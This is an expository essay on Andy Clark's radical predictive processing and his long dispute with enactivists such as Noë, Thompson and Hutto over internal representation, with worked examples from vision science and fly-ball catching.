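# Andy Clark's "Radical Predictive Processing" and the dispute with enactivists over representation

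## Predictive processing, enactivism and internal representation

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatches to correct its predictions or guide action. Its defenders usually add that the predictions come from an inner model, and this description has led philosophers to dispute whether a brain that works by predicting its input thereby represents the world. An internal representation is an inner state that stands for something and guides behaviour by doing so. Much of cognitive science assumes that brains have many such states. Enactivism, a family of views that explain mind through a living creature's activity in its environment, developed largely in opposition to that assumption.

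The philosopher Andy Clark stands between the two camps. He became known in the 1990s for work on how thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, and later became a leading philosophical advocate of predictive processing. In *Radical predictive processing*, Clark (2015) argued that the theory fits enactivism much better than its talk of inner models suggests. He still spoke of inner models, for reasons that went back almost two decades.

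### Action-oriented representation

In *Being There*, Clark (1997) treated intelligent behaviour as the joint product of brain, body and world. He rejected the view that the brain does nearly all the work, with perception building a detailed inner model of the surroundings, reasoning operating on that model, and the body carrying out the result. He concluded that the brain uses a different kind of representation, rather than none at all, and gave a small robot as an example.

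The roboticist Maja Matarić described the robot, Toto, in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990). Toto sensed its surroundings by sonar. Reflex-like rules in its lowest layer of control together made it follow walls. A second layer picked out landmarks from the robot's own motion, and a third linked the landmarks into a map. The map recorded a narrow corridor, for instance, as forward movement combined with short sonar readings on both sides. When Toto had to return to a remembered place, activation spread through the linked landmarks and yielded the shortest route. A later paper, *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, reports that Matarić tested the robot in more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, so the method coped with more than the "simple maze" of Clark's retelling.

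Clark was interested in the form of the map. An ordinary map shows where things are, and a planner must then work out how to move. Toto's map recorded the relation between two places as the movements that had taken the robot from one to the other. Clark (1998) observed in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind* that no further system therefore had to consult the map and plan a route. He calls such an inner state an action-oriented representation, which describes the world in terms of what the creature can do in it. These states save time and computation. Action-neutral representations may be more flexible, because a creature can use the same description for many purposes, but each use takes extra work. Clark suspected that action-neutral representations are rather rare in biological cognition and that humans have them because of public language.

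### How predictive processing works

David Marr's account of vision, developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, runs from the bottom up. Early stages of the visual system detect differences in light intensity, later stages find edges and lines, and still later stages assemble these into surfaces and finally a three-dimensional model of the scene. Predictive processing reverses the main direction of flow. It holds that the brain has acquired a layered body of knowledge, the generative model, and that each layer uses what it has learned to predict the activity of the layer below, down to the signals arriving from the senses. Higher layers deal with things that extend over time and space, such as a baseball game in progress, while lower layers deal with local detail, such as the texture of a plastic cup.

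Clark illustrates top-down prediction with a printed mark that could be either a "13" or a "B". Someone reading along a row of numbers sees 13, while someone reading down a column of letters sees B. The mark fits both readings about equally well, so the difference must come from what the reader expects. The neighbouring numbers or letters make one prediction far more probable than the other before the eye reaches the mark. The older account also allowed context to adjust the upward flow, so the example does not refute it. The new theory differs in that it gives prediction the main role.

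Predictions often fail. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual input, and in the standard version of the theory only this error travels upwards. In *Embodied Prediction*, a companion paper also from 2015, Clark illustrates this with a guessing game. One player tries to describe a room that only the other can see, and suggests a vase of yellow flowers on a table. The other player, who speaks only to correct mistakes, objects to the colour. The first player tries red and hears nothing more. The single objection conveyed a lot of information because the silence about everything else confirmed the vase, the flowers and the table. Similarly, the error equals the input minus the prediction, so adding the error to the prediction restores the input, and the brain loses nothing by passing on only the error. Clark cautions that sending only error upwards is just one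 way of implementing the theory. Michael Spratling has developed a variant that keeps the main principles but arranges the flow differently.

Errors also drive learning. After a failed prediction, the connections that produced it change slightly in whatever direction would have made the error smaller. Nobody has to label the data, because the input itself supplies the correction. For example, trying to predict the next word of a sentence is a good way to learn grammar, which in turn helps a person predict the next word.

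Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave an influential early demonstration in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999). They trained an artificial neural network, initially with random connections, on several thousand small patches cut from five images of natural scenes. The network's only task was prediction. Its second layer predicted the activity of the first, the first layer predicted the image patch, and the errors passed back up. After training, the first layer picked out edges and bars at particular orientations, much as certain cells in the visual cortex do. The second layer had learned combinations of these features that covered a larger area.

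The network also reproduced a puzzling property of some cells in the visual cortex, which respond vigorously to a short line but weaken or fall silent when the line grows longer. If these cells simply detected lines, a longer line should hardly weaken their response. Rao and Ballard proposed that the cells signal errors in prediction. In natural scenes a short stretch of edge usually belongs to a longer one, so the second layer of the trained network came to predict long lines, and an isolated short line produced an error. Of 32 error-signalling units in the central part of the first layer, 28 showed the effect. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback from the second layer, only five of the 28 still did. The simulation showed that prediction can produce this behaviour, but not that it does so in a living cortex. In 2015 Clark described the evidence for the wider theory as substantial but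 incomplete.

Not every error deserves the same attention. A glimpse through fog is a poor reason to abandon a firm expectation, while a clear view in daylight is a good one. The theory therefore includes precision weighting: the brain turns the influence of a prediction error up or down according to its estimated reliability. The simplest textbook case shows the arithmetic. Where an expectation and a sensory reading both carry normally distributed uncertainty, the best combined estimate is

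estimate = expectation + w × (reading − expectation),

where w is the precision of the reading divided by the sum of the two precisions, and precision is the inverse of the variance. Suppose a driver expects a junction 20 metres ahead and a glimpse suggests 26. If the two are equally precise, w is one half and the estimate comes to 23 metres. If the glimpse is three times as precise as the expectation, the estimate rises to 24.5. In fog, with the ratio the other way round, it stays at 21.5. The brain has to estimate the precisions too, and it may get them wrong.

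The brain can reduce error in perception by changing its predictions, and in movement by changing the sensory input. According to active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, movement occurs when the body makes the brain's predictions about bodily sensations come true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations from muscles and joints that a raised arm would produce. The arm is still hanging down, which produces an error that reflexes in the spinal cord cancel by moving the arm. The prediction replaces the motor command of older theories. As support, Clark cites the finding that the downward connections in the motor cortex resemble the backward connections of the visual cortex, which carry predictions on this theory, more closely than they resemble the forward ones. The similarity is suggestive, but connections with similar structures could still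 have different functions.

In predictive processing, perception and action form a loop. Predictions lead to movements, which bring in new input that tests the predictions. Enactivists had put a similar loop at the centre of their account of mind well before predictive processing became prominent, but they drew a quite different conclusion from it.

### Enacting a world

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued against the idea that the world's features are already fixed and the mind must recover them. In a passage quoted in Thompson's *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* (2025), they described cognition as "not the representation of a pregiven world by a pregiven mind" but the enactment of both through a history of action. More specifically, they claimed that perception consists in action guided by perception,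 and that cognitive structures emerge from the recurring patterns of sensing and moving that allow perception to guide action.

Structural coupling is the process by which an organism and its environment shape each other over time until they fit. An organism enacts a world by bringing forth, through this history, the surroundings that matter to it and the problems it faces. Colour was one of the book's main examples. Animal species differ widely in the colours they can perceive, and on the enactive view the environment contains no single set of colours that they all detect more or less successfully. Each species' colours depend partly on its own ways of sensing and moving. Thompson now adds biological examples of organisms that physically change their surroundings, by building nests and dams or altering soil chemistry.

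The approach owes much to the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who pointed out that an organism's earlier movements expose it to the stimulation it receives later, so behaviour causes stimulation as much as stimulation causes behaviour. He compared the organism to a keyboard that moves about to offer different keys to a monotonously striking hammer. Clark likes the image but objects to the monotonous hammer, because the stimulation the world supplies is itself varied.

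One objection is that mountains and rivers existed before anyone enacted them. Thompson replies that "world" here means the world as it appears to a creature, with some things in the foreground and others in the background, all related in ways that matter to it, rather than the universe as physics describes it. On a modest reading, this implies only that a creature's body and activity determine which parts of its surroundings it encounters, which few opponents would dispute. Thompson makes the stronger claim that the perceiver's activity helps to make the objects of perception what they are, including their shapes as well as their colours. This would remove the basis for comparing an inner picture with an independent original. The argument applies most directly to representations that aim to copy the world as it is apart from any perceiver. It is less clear that it applies to a map like Toto's,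 which described places only through the robot's own movements.

Thompson argues that predictive processing undermines itself. If people only ever experience the content of their brain's model, then the brain that neuroscientists study is also part of that content, and not the physical organ the theory was meant to explain. The objection has force against writers who describe perception as a controlled hallucination, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth does. But the mechanism of prediction and error doesn't require that description. A creature might use its brain's predictions to perceive its surroundings without perceiving the predictions themselves.

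Enactivists also disagree among themselves. Varela, Thompson and Rosch held that a living creature and its world bring each other forth. According to Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory, perceptual experience consists in using practical knowledge of how sensory input changes with movement. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, hold that basic forms of mind, including perception, have no content.

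### Representation and content

Who is right in this dispute depends a good deal on what counts as a representation. Clark distinguished two senses in 1998. In the weak sense, an inner state stands in for something if it carries information about that thing and helps control behaviour. Some neurons in rats meet this standard, because their activity follows the direction of the head and helps steer the rat through mazes. In the strong sense, the state must also be able to guide suitable behaviour when the thing is absent or does not exist, as when someone plans next year's holiday or counts the windows of a former home from memory. Clark regards the strong cases as the clear ones. Toto's map partly meets the strong standard, since the robot could use its record of a landmark to head for a place it was not sensing.

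Clark also described how strong representation might grow out of prediction. Feedback from a moving arm seems to take 200 to 500 milliseconds to have any effect, yet people correct a reach within the first 70. Engineers who face similar delays in chemical plants add a circuit that uses the system's previous state and the latest command to predict the feedback before it arrives. Some neuroscientific evidence suggests that the brain has such a circuit. Clark took up the philosopher Rick Grush's further conjecture that people rehearse a movement in imagination by running the same circuit on its own while the body keeps still. A prediction that first guided a real reach would then stand in for a reach that is not taking place.

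A critic can accept all of this and still ask whether such states have content. A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. A road map that shows a bridge where there is none, for example, is inaccurate. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, so a forester can count the rings to find out how old the tree is. In a very bad year, though, a tree may fail to form a complete ring, and a forester who counts the rings will then get the age wrong. The mistake is the forester's, and it would be odd to attribute it to the tree, because the rings are an effect of its growth.

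It is not obvious that tracking something amounts to having content about it that could be true or false, even if the tracking state also controls behaviour, as Clark's weak sense requires. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the heating on and off. If someone holds a match to the strip in a cold room, the heating goes off, but few people would say that the strip has a false belief about the room's temperature.

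A predictive brain seems a better candidate for having representations than a tree or a thermostat, because its predictions can fail and it responds to the failure. But it compares a predicted signal with a received one, and both are inside the skull. A mismatch means only that the signal was not as predicted. To conclude that the brain was also wrong about a teacup or a predator, one needs an account of what makes its prediction about those things, and Hutto and Myin deny that anyone has supplied one for basic perception.

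## Clark against Noë's sensorimotor theory, 2001 to 2012

Someone looking at a tomato sees only the side facing them, yet it looks like a whole tomato. The philosopher Alva Noë argues that the back seems present because the viewer knows in a practical way that stepping left or right would bring more of it into view. The sensorimotor theory, which he developed with the psychologist Kevin O'Regan, therefore doesn't require the brain to fill in the missing side in an inner picture. Clark admired the theory but spent about a decade arguing against its strongest claims. He thought it tied experience too closely to the details of the body, and his alternative relied on inner representations.

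### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë argue in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001) that seeing is a skilled way of exploring the world. When a person looks at the middle of a horizontal line and then shifts their gaze upwards, the line's image on the curved retina bends. If the gaze moves along the line instead, the image hardly changes, because one stretch of a straight line is just like the next. The brain's input would also hardly change, even if the connections between eye and brain were scrambled, since the same cells would respond before and after the movement. A brain could therefore detect straightness from the way its input changes, without first constructing an undistorted picture.

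O'Regan and Noë call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies. They identify the visual quality of a shape with the whole set of distortions it would undergo as the shape or the viewer moved. Other contingencies distinguish the senses. A blink interrupts vision but not hearing. Walking forwards makes the image on the retina expand, whereas walking towards a sound makes it louder.

Theories about the brain alone leave open why seeing feels different from hearing. If neuroscientists found that conscious vision always goes with electrical rhythms of 40 to 70 cycles per second, one could still ask why those rhythms should feel like seeing. O'Regan and Noë tried to explain the difference by the rules, or sensorimotor contingencies, that govern each sense. In *Is Seeing All It Seems?* (2002), Clark thought this might explain why one experience differs from another, but not why there is any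 experience at all. He imagined a table-tennis robot that learns how its camera input varies with movement and uses this knowledge to pursue a goal, such as winning by no more than three points. The robot seems to meet O'Regan and Noë's conditions for visual awareness, which require a creature to use its mastery of the contingencies in thought and planning. They replied that the robot was far too simple to see as animals do, although they had also written that machines are aware to the extent that they can plan.

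Noë extended the theory in his 2004 book *Action in Perception*. In *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), he models perception on a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered room. He contrasts this with photography, where someone has to carry the camera to the right spot but the carrying is no part of the picture. He argues that movement is more than a preliminary to perception. Sensorimotor knowledge, in his view, constitutes the ability to perceive, meaning that it is part of that ability and not just one of its causes. Noë accepts that the brain very likely contains internal representations, even ones with content, but he denies that perceiving consists in building them.

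Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from sensory substitution, in which a device supplies one sense with information that normally comes through another. In the tactile system that Paul Bach-y-Rita pioneered, a camera drives an array of vibrating points on the skin, and some users have reported feeling as if they saw a ball looming towards them. A system called The Voice turns the picture from a head-mounted camera into sound, with height converted to pitch, brightness to loudness, and left-to-right position to stereo balance. With practice, users of the early versions learned to tell plants from statues and crosses from circles. Noë's theory explains both why these devices work and why the experience they give is only partly visual. A looming object produces much the same pattern of change through the skin as through the eye, but the devices convey fine differences of colour poorly.

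Noë also cites people who wore goggles that distorted the light entering their eyes. At first, a participant in Ivo Kohler's experiments saw familiar shapes dissolve and re-form with every movement of the head, and walls seemed to slant down to the road. This was more than the simple displacement one would expect. The light reaching the eyes was sharp and full of information, so Noë attributes the disruption to a breakdown in the wearer's sensorimotor knowledge. With active exploration the wearers adapted, and things eventually looked to be where they were. Taking the goggles off then caused the same disruption again.

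These findings make it hard to think of vision as a kind of photograph. They are weaker evidence that sensorimotor knowledge constitutes experience, because a brain that used movement to calibrate its visual system would also need time to adjust to goggles or a new device. Clark (2008) interprets the evidence this way in *Supersizing the Mind*. He argues that movement helps tune the neural machinery on which experience depends, and that the substitution devices succeed to the extent that they deliver the same broad information as the optic nerve.

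### Three challenges

Clark first objected to the theory in *Sensorimotor chauvinism?* (Clark and Toribio, 2001), which was published alongside it. He and Toribio questioned whether every difference in sensorimotor contingencies must make a difference to conscious visual experience. If one person's eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than another's, their contingencies differ slightly, but it doesn't obviously follow that the world looks different to them. Clark and Toribio use "sensorimotor chauvinist" for someone who insists without good reason that exactly the same experience requires exactly the same sensorimotor profile.

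O'Regan and Noë accepted the consequence. They replied that creatures with quite different bodies could have broadly similar experiences, but that any physical difference brings some difference in the quality of experience. In his 2004 book, Noë wrote that seeing as humans do requires "a sensory organ and a body like ours". Clark thought that only experiments could settle which physical differences matter, and that O'Regan and Noë had built an answer into their theory.

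In *Vision as Dance?* (2006), Clark put three challenges to Noë. The account of them here follows his fuller treatment in *Supersizing the Mind*.

Noë first has to say what a perceiver's sensorimotor knowledge is about. In his terms, a round plate seen from an angle has an elliptical perspectival shape, and to see the plate as round is to understand how this shape would vary with movement. If the knowledge is about how things look, the theory explains experience by appealing to more experience. The claim that every difference in experience goes with a difference in the sensorimotor pattern also becomes trivial, because the pattern is made up of experiences. If the knowledge is about stimulation of the retina, the theory is informative, but it implies that tiny differences between eyes affect how things look. O'Regan and Noë once qualified their requirement of identical bodies with the words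 "at least in relevant respects", which would avoid this implication if they could say what makes a respect relevant.

In his second challenge, Clark accepts that movement matters but questions whether it does more than cause experience. Noë compares experiencing the detail of a visual scene to reading a newspaper online, where the whole issue is at hand although the computer stores only the current page. Clark likes the comparison but thinks it leaves open what the experience of rich detail depends on at a given moment. It might depend on the eye movements that fetch the detail, on implicit knowledge of those movements, or only on the fact that the detail is easy to get. He suspects the last, which would mean that creatures that fetched the detail by quite different routines could have the same experience. Clark accepts that parts of the mind can lie outside the head, and he and David Chalmers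 have argued that a notebook can hold some of the beliefs of a man with Alzheimer's disease. But he thinks the case for extending conscious experience beyond the brain is much weaker.

Clark's third challenge is a rival theory, which he calls sensorimotor summarizing. Controlling a reach requires exact, constantly updated information about where an object is relative to the hand. Deciding what to reach for requires recognising an object, such as a cup, from any angle and at any distance. A code that suits one of these jobs is poorly suited to the other. Clark proposes that conscious vision serves the second job and samples the details of sensing and moving only coarsely. He borrows a comparison from the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, in which an operator on Earth picks out a rock on a screen and tells a rover on Mars to fetch it. The operator needs to know what the rover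 can do, but not how its wheels turn, because the rover computes the distances and movements itself.

This is still a theory of skills, but the skills that matter for experience are recognising, sorting, comparing and choosing, which animals with different eyes and limbs might share. Clark explains these skills by inner representations suited to reasoning and planning. In *Being There* he had stressed action-oriented representations, but here he gives the main role in conscious vision to representations less closely tied to immediate action.

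### Patient DF and the disc illusion

Clark took his main evidence from Milner and Goodale's theory of two visual pathways. The ventral stream runs from the visual cortex towards the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious sight, while the dorsal stream runs up to the parietal lobe and guides movement. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the ventral stream of a patient known as DF, who could not identify objects by sight. Milner and Goodale showed her a slot that they could turn to different angles. She failed when asked to rotate a hand-held card to match the slot's angle, while a control participant of similar age succeeded. But when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle as she reached.

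People with optic ataxia, which results from damage to the dorsal stream, show the reverse pattern. They can report the angle of the slot but cannot orient the card to fit it. They do somewhat better if the experimenter removes the slot and, after a delay, asks them to hold the card as they would have done, because they can then rely on memory. DF could not do the task at all after a delay. Clark concludes that conscious sight belongs with memory and reasoning, and that a separate system guides the hand from moment to moment.

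O'Regan and Noë described DF as partially aware of the slot, since she could use what she saw to guide her actions. Clark objects that this treats any use of visual information as awareness, when the case seems to show that a person can use visual information without being aware of it.

Later research has complicated the case without overturning it. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that DF's grip no longer matched an object's size when she could see the object but not touch it. In 2014 Robert Whitwell and colleagues found that her grip did follow the visible size as long as her fingers closed on something at the end of the reach, even if that thing was always the same width. Touch therefore seems to play a larger part in her performance than Clark's account allowed. But these experiments concerned grasping, and DF's inability to see shapes consciously was never in doubt.

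Clark's evidence from healthy people has fared much worse. In the Ebbinghaus or Titchener illusion, a disc in a ring of small circles looks larger than an equal disc in a ring of large ones. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale made a version with thin poker chips in 1995. They asked participants to pick up the left-hand disc if the two looked equal and the right-hand disc if they looked different, so that each choice showed whether the illusion was working. The illusion worked, but participants still opened their finger and thumb to fit the disc's true size before their hand reached it, so the illusion apparently did not affect their grip.

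Volker Franz and colleagues argued in 2000 that the comparison was unfair because participants judged the two discs against each other, which combines the effects of both rings, but grasped only one disc at a time. With better-matched tasks, the illusion affected judgement and grip about equally. Defenders of the original result suggested that the hand was avoiding the surrounding circles as obstacles, which could look like an effect of the illusion. In 2016, Karl Kopiske and colleagues published a test of this suggestion with 144 participants in four laboratories. The illusion did affect grasping, and obstacle avoidance could not explain the effect. The disc experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that separate systems compute size for sight and for action.

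Clark's argument didn't depend on the two streams being wholly separate, and in *Is Seeing All It Seems?* he had already said that Milner and Goodale probably overstated their independence. He also cited other experiments. Bruce Bridgeman and colleagues asked people to follow a target with their eyes and point to it, and sometimes moved it slightly without warning. Participants corrected their eye movements and their pointing without noticing that the target had moved. In a similar study by Wong and Mack, when the target vanished and participants had to point to where it had been, they pointed to its original position. Conscious sight evidently misses some information that guides movement. But an unnoticed jump changes the input, not the rules that link input to movement. The results are therefore more direct evidence against the idea that conscious vision steers every movement than against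 Noë's claim about the rules.

### The held note and the steam whistle

The tomato suits the sensorimotor theory because its hidden side is still there to be seen. In *That lonesome whistle*, Clark (2006) used an example from the philosopher Sean Kelly in which the missing part no longer exists. A soprano holds a high note until it sounds as if it has been going on for a very long time. No head movement could bring back the earlier part of the note, so the listener's sense of its length cannot consist in knowing how to gain access to that part.

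Noë had suggested in correspondence that musical understanding might explain the experience, as knowledge of a language allows people to hear meanings in speech. Clark replied that a child hearing the long wail of an American steam train for the first time has no knowledge of steam whistles to draw on, but surely hears the sound as long. He added that he remembered his first steam whistle as more than mere noise, and that steam whistles still sounded the same to him. If so, his experience had stayed the same even though his expectations had changed.

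Noë replied in *Experience of the world in time* (2006). He agreed that nobody has access to past sounds but denied that his theory required such access. A tomato exists all at once, so its back can be present while it is out of view, but a note is an event and never exists as a whole at any one moment. Its earlier parts do not seem to be hidden somewhere. According to Noë, the listener hears the present sound as the continuation of something, with a trajectory that points back to what has happened and forward to what may come. The listener does have access to the singer and what she is doing.

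Noë still maintained that, to a first approximation, no experience is wholly new. Someone who doesn't know a language can barely hear where one word stops and the next begins, and unfamiliar music sounds richer and more structured after repeated listening. The child hears the whistle against a background of earlier sounds and hears it as the sound of a train.

Noë's distinction between objects and events deals well with the part of the note that is no longer sounding. His positive account less clearly avoids the explanation Clark thought simplest, which is that the listener comes to represent the sound as having lasted a long time. Noë denies that experiences are representations, but he says that a present sound "refers to" earlier ones. That seems to give the sound something very like content, since it could refer to a beginning that never took place. His appeal to the singer's action also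 doesn't cover every case, because a listener who has no idea what is producing a steady tone can still hear that it has gone on for a while.

He also conceded that no sharp line separates sensorimotor knowledge from the other kinds that perceivers draw on. This makes the theory more believable but less distinctive, because most theories of perception give background knowledge some role. He did not address Clark's claim that the whistle still sounds the same, nor his examples of toothache and the taste of a chili pepper. The pain and the taste may change a little as the body moves, but neither seems to consist in expectations about such changes.

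### Knowledge, skill and prediction

Other enactivists thought Noë had conceded too much to the traditional view of the mind. In *Knowing What?*, Daniel Hutto called the sensorimotor approach too conservative. Its appeal to knowledge and expectations suggests that perceivers carry information about how their input will change, which sounds much like internal representation. Silverman (2017) defends the appeal to knowledge but takes that knowledge to be a bodily skill, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Victor Loughlin drops the appeal altogether and explains experience by the perceiver's activity.

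Silverman's proposal may satisfy Hutto, but it does not by itself answer Clark, who could ask which details of a bodily skill affect experience. Loughlin avoids the question of what the knowledge is about, but this somewhat weakens the explanation of the tomato. That explanation depended on movements the viewer could make but isn't making, so a defender who gives up the knowledge needs another way to connect those movements with how the tomato looks now.

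Clark changed his approach in 2012. The philosopher Dave Ward had argued that enactivists understand experience as involving the world from the start, so Clark's search for its basis inside the head missed the point. Clark replied in *Dreaming the Whole Cat*, whose title recalls Noë's example of a cat behind a picket fence. The viewer sees only strips of fur between the slats but has a sense of a whole cat. Clark explained this by the brain's generative model, which predicts a whole cat, and the visible strips confirm the prediction. The same model can run when little input arrives from outside, which would explain how people imagine cats and dream of them. On this account, experience doesn't need the world to be present at the time, though the brain needed the world to acquire its model.

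Noë had already considered dreams in *Action in Perception*. He pointed out that they tend to be unstable and poor in detail, as one would expect if waking experience depended on the world for its stability and detail. Clark can accept this, because on his view sensory input normally constrains the brain's predictions. They disagree about whether the world's contribution is part of the experience or one of its causes, and dreams alone do not settle this. Dreams show that some visual experience can occur without an object, which is compatible with waking perception being a different kind of experience.

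The neuroscientist Anil Seth combined the two theories in 2014. He proposed that the brain's model predicts both the input it is receiving and the input it would receive if the body moved. Noë's practical knowledge of the back of the tomato then becomes a set of predictions about what a person would see if they stepped to the side. Seth suggested that the more of these predictions the model contains, the more real an object seems. He applied this to synaesthesia, in which a person might see red whenever they look at a certain black letter, but not take the red to be a real feature of the page. On his account, the red seems less real than a tomato's because the model contains few predictions about how it would change with movement. A cloudless sky is harder for Seth to explain, because it changes very little as a person walks beneath it but seems as real as the tomato.

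## The 2015 paper: how a predictive brain can be frugal

Seth's account of the tomato seems to require a large inner model containing predictions about movements a person may never make. Clark had long argued that brains avoid using such models when they can. In his 2015 paper, he tried to show that a brain built for prediction would do the same.

### Two readings of one theory

On the reading Clark calls Conservative Predictive Processing, the brain uses its senses to activate a rich inner copy of the world. The creature can then "throw away the world" and use the copy to plan its actions. On the reading he calls Radical Predictive Processing, the brain predicts only as much as it needs to act well, and relies on the body and the surroundings for much of the rest of the task.

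The two readings also differ over what prediction error is, as Clark explained in *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, a post on the philosophy site The Brains Blog. On the conservative reading, an error is sensory information that the brain has not yet explained, while on the radical reading it is information that the creature has not yet used to guide its dealings with the world. Clark called the new label partly cosmetic, because the mathematics is the same either way, and admitted that some of his earlier work had encouraged the conservative reading.

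Clark borrowed the phrase "productive laziness" from the philosopher Aaron Sloman for the kind of economy he had in mind. Honda's robot Asimo walks by controlling its joint angles very precisely, which uses a lot of energy. Some simple toys with no motor or control system can walk down a gentle slope because of their shape and the way their weight is distributed. Clark's main example of a lazy solution in perception comes from baseball.

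### Catching a fly ball

An outfielder has a few seconds to reach the place where a high ball will come down. The fielder could estimate the ball's speed and direction, compute the landing point and run there. In 1968 Seville Chapman proposed a method that requires less computation. The fielder watches the ball's angle of elevation, which is the angle between the horizontal and the line from eye to ball, and runs so that the tangent of this angle rises at a constant rate. The tangent is the ball's height above the eye divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

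Suppose the ball starts at eye height, travels straight towards the fielder and meets no air resistance. If its forward speed is u, its upward speed is v and gravity is g, then after t seconds

height = vt − ½gt².

The ball returns to eye height at time T = 2v/g, so the height also equals ½gt(T − t). For a fielder standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball is u(T − t), because the ball has T − t seconds left to travel. Therefore

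tangent = ½gt(T − t) / [u(T − t)] = gt/2u.

Only t changes during the flight, so the tangent rises steadily. With g = 10 m/s², a forward speed of 10 m/s and an upward speed of 15 m/s, the ball stays in the air for 3 seconds and lands 30 metres away. It is 10 metres up after 1 second and again after 2 seconds. Here is the view from three positions.

| Fielder's distance from the batter | Tangent after 1 second | Tangent after 2 seconds | Rise of the tangent | Correct response |
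|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.5 | 1.0 | Steady | Stay |
| 40 m | 0.33 | 0.5 | Slowing | Run in |
| 25 m | 0.67 | 2.0 | Speeding up | Run back |

The rule also works for a moving fielder. If she keeps the tangent equal to ct, where c is any positive constant, her distance from the ball is the height divided by ct, or g(T − t)/2c, which shrinks to zero at time T. The fielder who starts at 40 metres can satisfy the rule by running in at a steady 3.3 m/s, and she reaches the 30-metre mark just as the ball does, without needing to know where the mark is.

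Real fielders seem to run this way. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed skilled fielders chasing balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away and found that they ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent at zero. For balls to one side, McLeod, Reed and Dienes added a rule about how fast the fielder turns to keep the ball in view. A simulated fielder that followed both rules took the same paths as real ones. Clark adds that people do badly when they have to stand still and predict where a ball will land, as one would expect if their usual method depends on running.

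However, a fielder who computed the landing point might take much the same path. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested Chapman's rule with virtual balls that broke the laws of physics. Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and chased the balls around a space 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). Some balls left their curved path on the way down and descended in a straight line (The Brown Daily Herald, *brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore*, 2010). The experimenters compared Chapman's rule with two other theories: that fielders compute the flight from an inner model of the physical world, and that they run so as to make the ball's image appear to travel in a straight line. The players' movements fitted Chapman's rule.

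Catching a fly ball is an odd example for a theory of the predictive brain, since the university announced that prediction has little to do with it. Clark thinks the brain predicts that the ball's image will not accelerate, which is much simpler than predicting where the ball will land. The fielder cancels any error by running. The prediction is more a target than a forecast, like the predicted sensations that raise an arm in active inference.

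### Accuracy minus complexity

Clark needs a reason to expect predictive brains to prefer such methods, and he finds it in the way the theory scores models. A model's worth is its accuracy minus its complexity. In variational Bayesian statistics, which supplies the mathematics for Friston's version of the theory, the score is

score = E_q[ln p(s | θ)] − KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)].

Here s is the sensory data, and θ stands for the unknown quantities in the model, such as the speed of a ball. The distribution p(θ) gives the probabilities of their possible values before the data arrive, and q(θ) gives the estimated probabilities afterwards. The first term, accuracy, is the log probability of the data given θ, averaged over q(θ). The second term, complexity, measures how far q(θ) has moved from p(θ) to fit the data, and it is zero if the two are the same. Clark describes complexity more loosely as a matter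 of how many parameters the model has. Extra parameters do tend to increase the penalty, because they give the model more to adjust.

A crude model can score higher than a detailed one. Suppose a detailed model of a ball's flight has an accuracy of −10 and a complexity of 7, for a score of −17. A rule of thumb fits the data slightly worse, at −12, but its complexity is only 2, so it scores −14. With ten times as much data, the accuracies might be −100 and −120, while the complexities grow much more slowly, to perhaps 12 and 3. The detailed model then scores higher, at −112 against −123. The penalty favours the simplest model that the evidence supports, but with enough evidence that model may be quite elaborate.

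Clark strengthens the preference for simplicity by counting only accuracy about the input that matters for the task. A fielder's model can then ignore the ball's spin or the faces in the crowd without being counted as less accurate. This is reasonable, but the formula doesn't determine which input matters, so something else has to.

Clark also infers too quickly that a less complex model needs less computation. He writes that minimising complexity requires reducing computation as far as the task allows, and The Brains Blog post traces the preference for simple models to a creature's need to save energy. But the formula measures how far estimates move, not how many steps a calculation takes. A model of a ball slowed by the air has only a few parameters, but calculating the landing point from it takes many small steps. Looking up the answer in a table of landing points for thousands of different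 hits takes almost no time, even though the table has thousands of parameters. Brains probably did evolve to save energy as well, but Clark has to add that assumption to the theory, because it does not follow from the formula.

### Choosing the cheap method

A method that needs little computation is useful only if the brain uses it at the right moment. Clark proposes that the brain does this through precision weighting. A prediction error with very little weight has almost no effect on later processing, so a change in the weights temporarily alters which parts of the brain influence one another. When a fielder chases a ball, her brain gives great weight to errors about the acceleration of the ball's image while, as Clark puts it, "not caring very much about anything else". In the extreme case, the brain might switch off higher-level predictions and respond to the senses alone. Slow learning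 must already have built the connections that the simpler method needs.

Clark offered little evidence that precision weighting switches real brains between strategies. He cited simple computer simulations of reaching in which changes in dopamine levels produced a similar switch. He also acknowledged that any system that estimates its own uncertainty could switch this way, and that MOSAIC, an earlier theory of movement, included such a mechanism. Finding that people switch strategies would therefore not show that predictive processing is true.

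In the comments on Clark's post, the philosopher Markos Valaris objected that choosing between acting and changing a prediction seems to need a procedure that the theory leaves out. A hungry person could remove an error by predicting that their stomach will stay empty, but they would do better to tolerate the error until they find food. Clark replied that learning settles most such choices in advance. A trained bobsledder, for example, has learned which errors to correct by moving and which to correct by revising an estimate. This answer works well for practised skills. Clark accepted that more decisions are needed when trained responses fail, though he thought that further layers of expertise often handle them.

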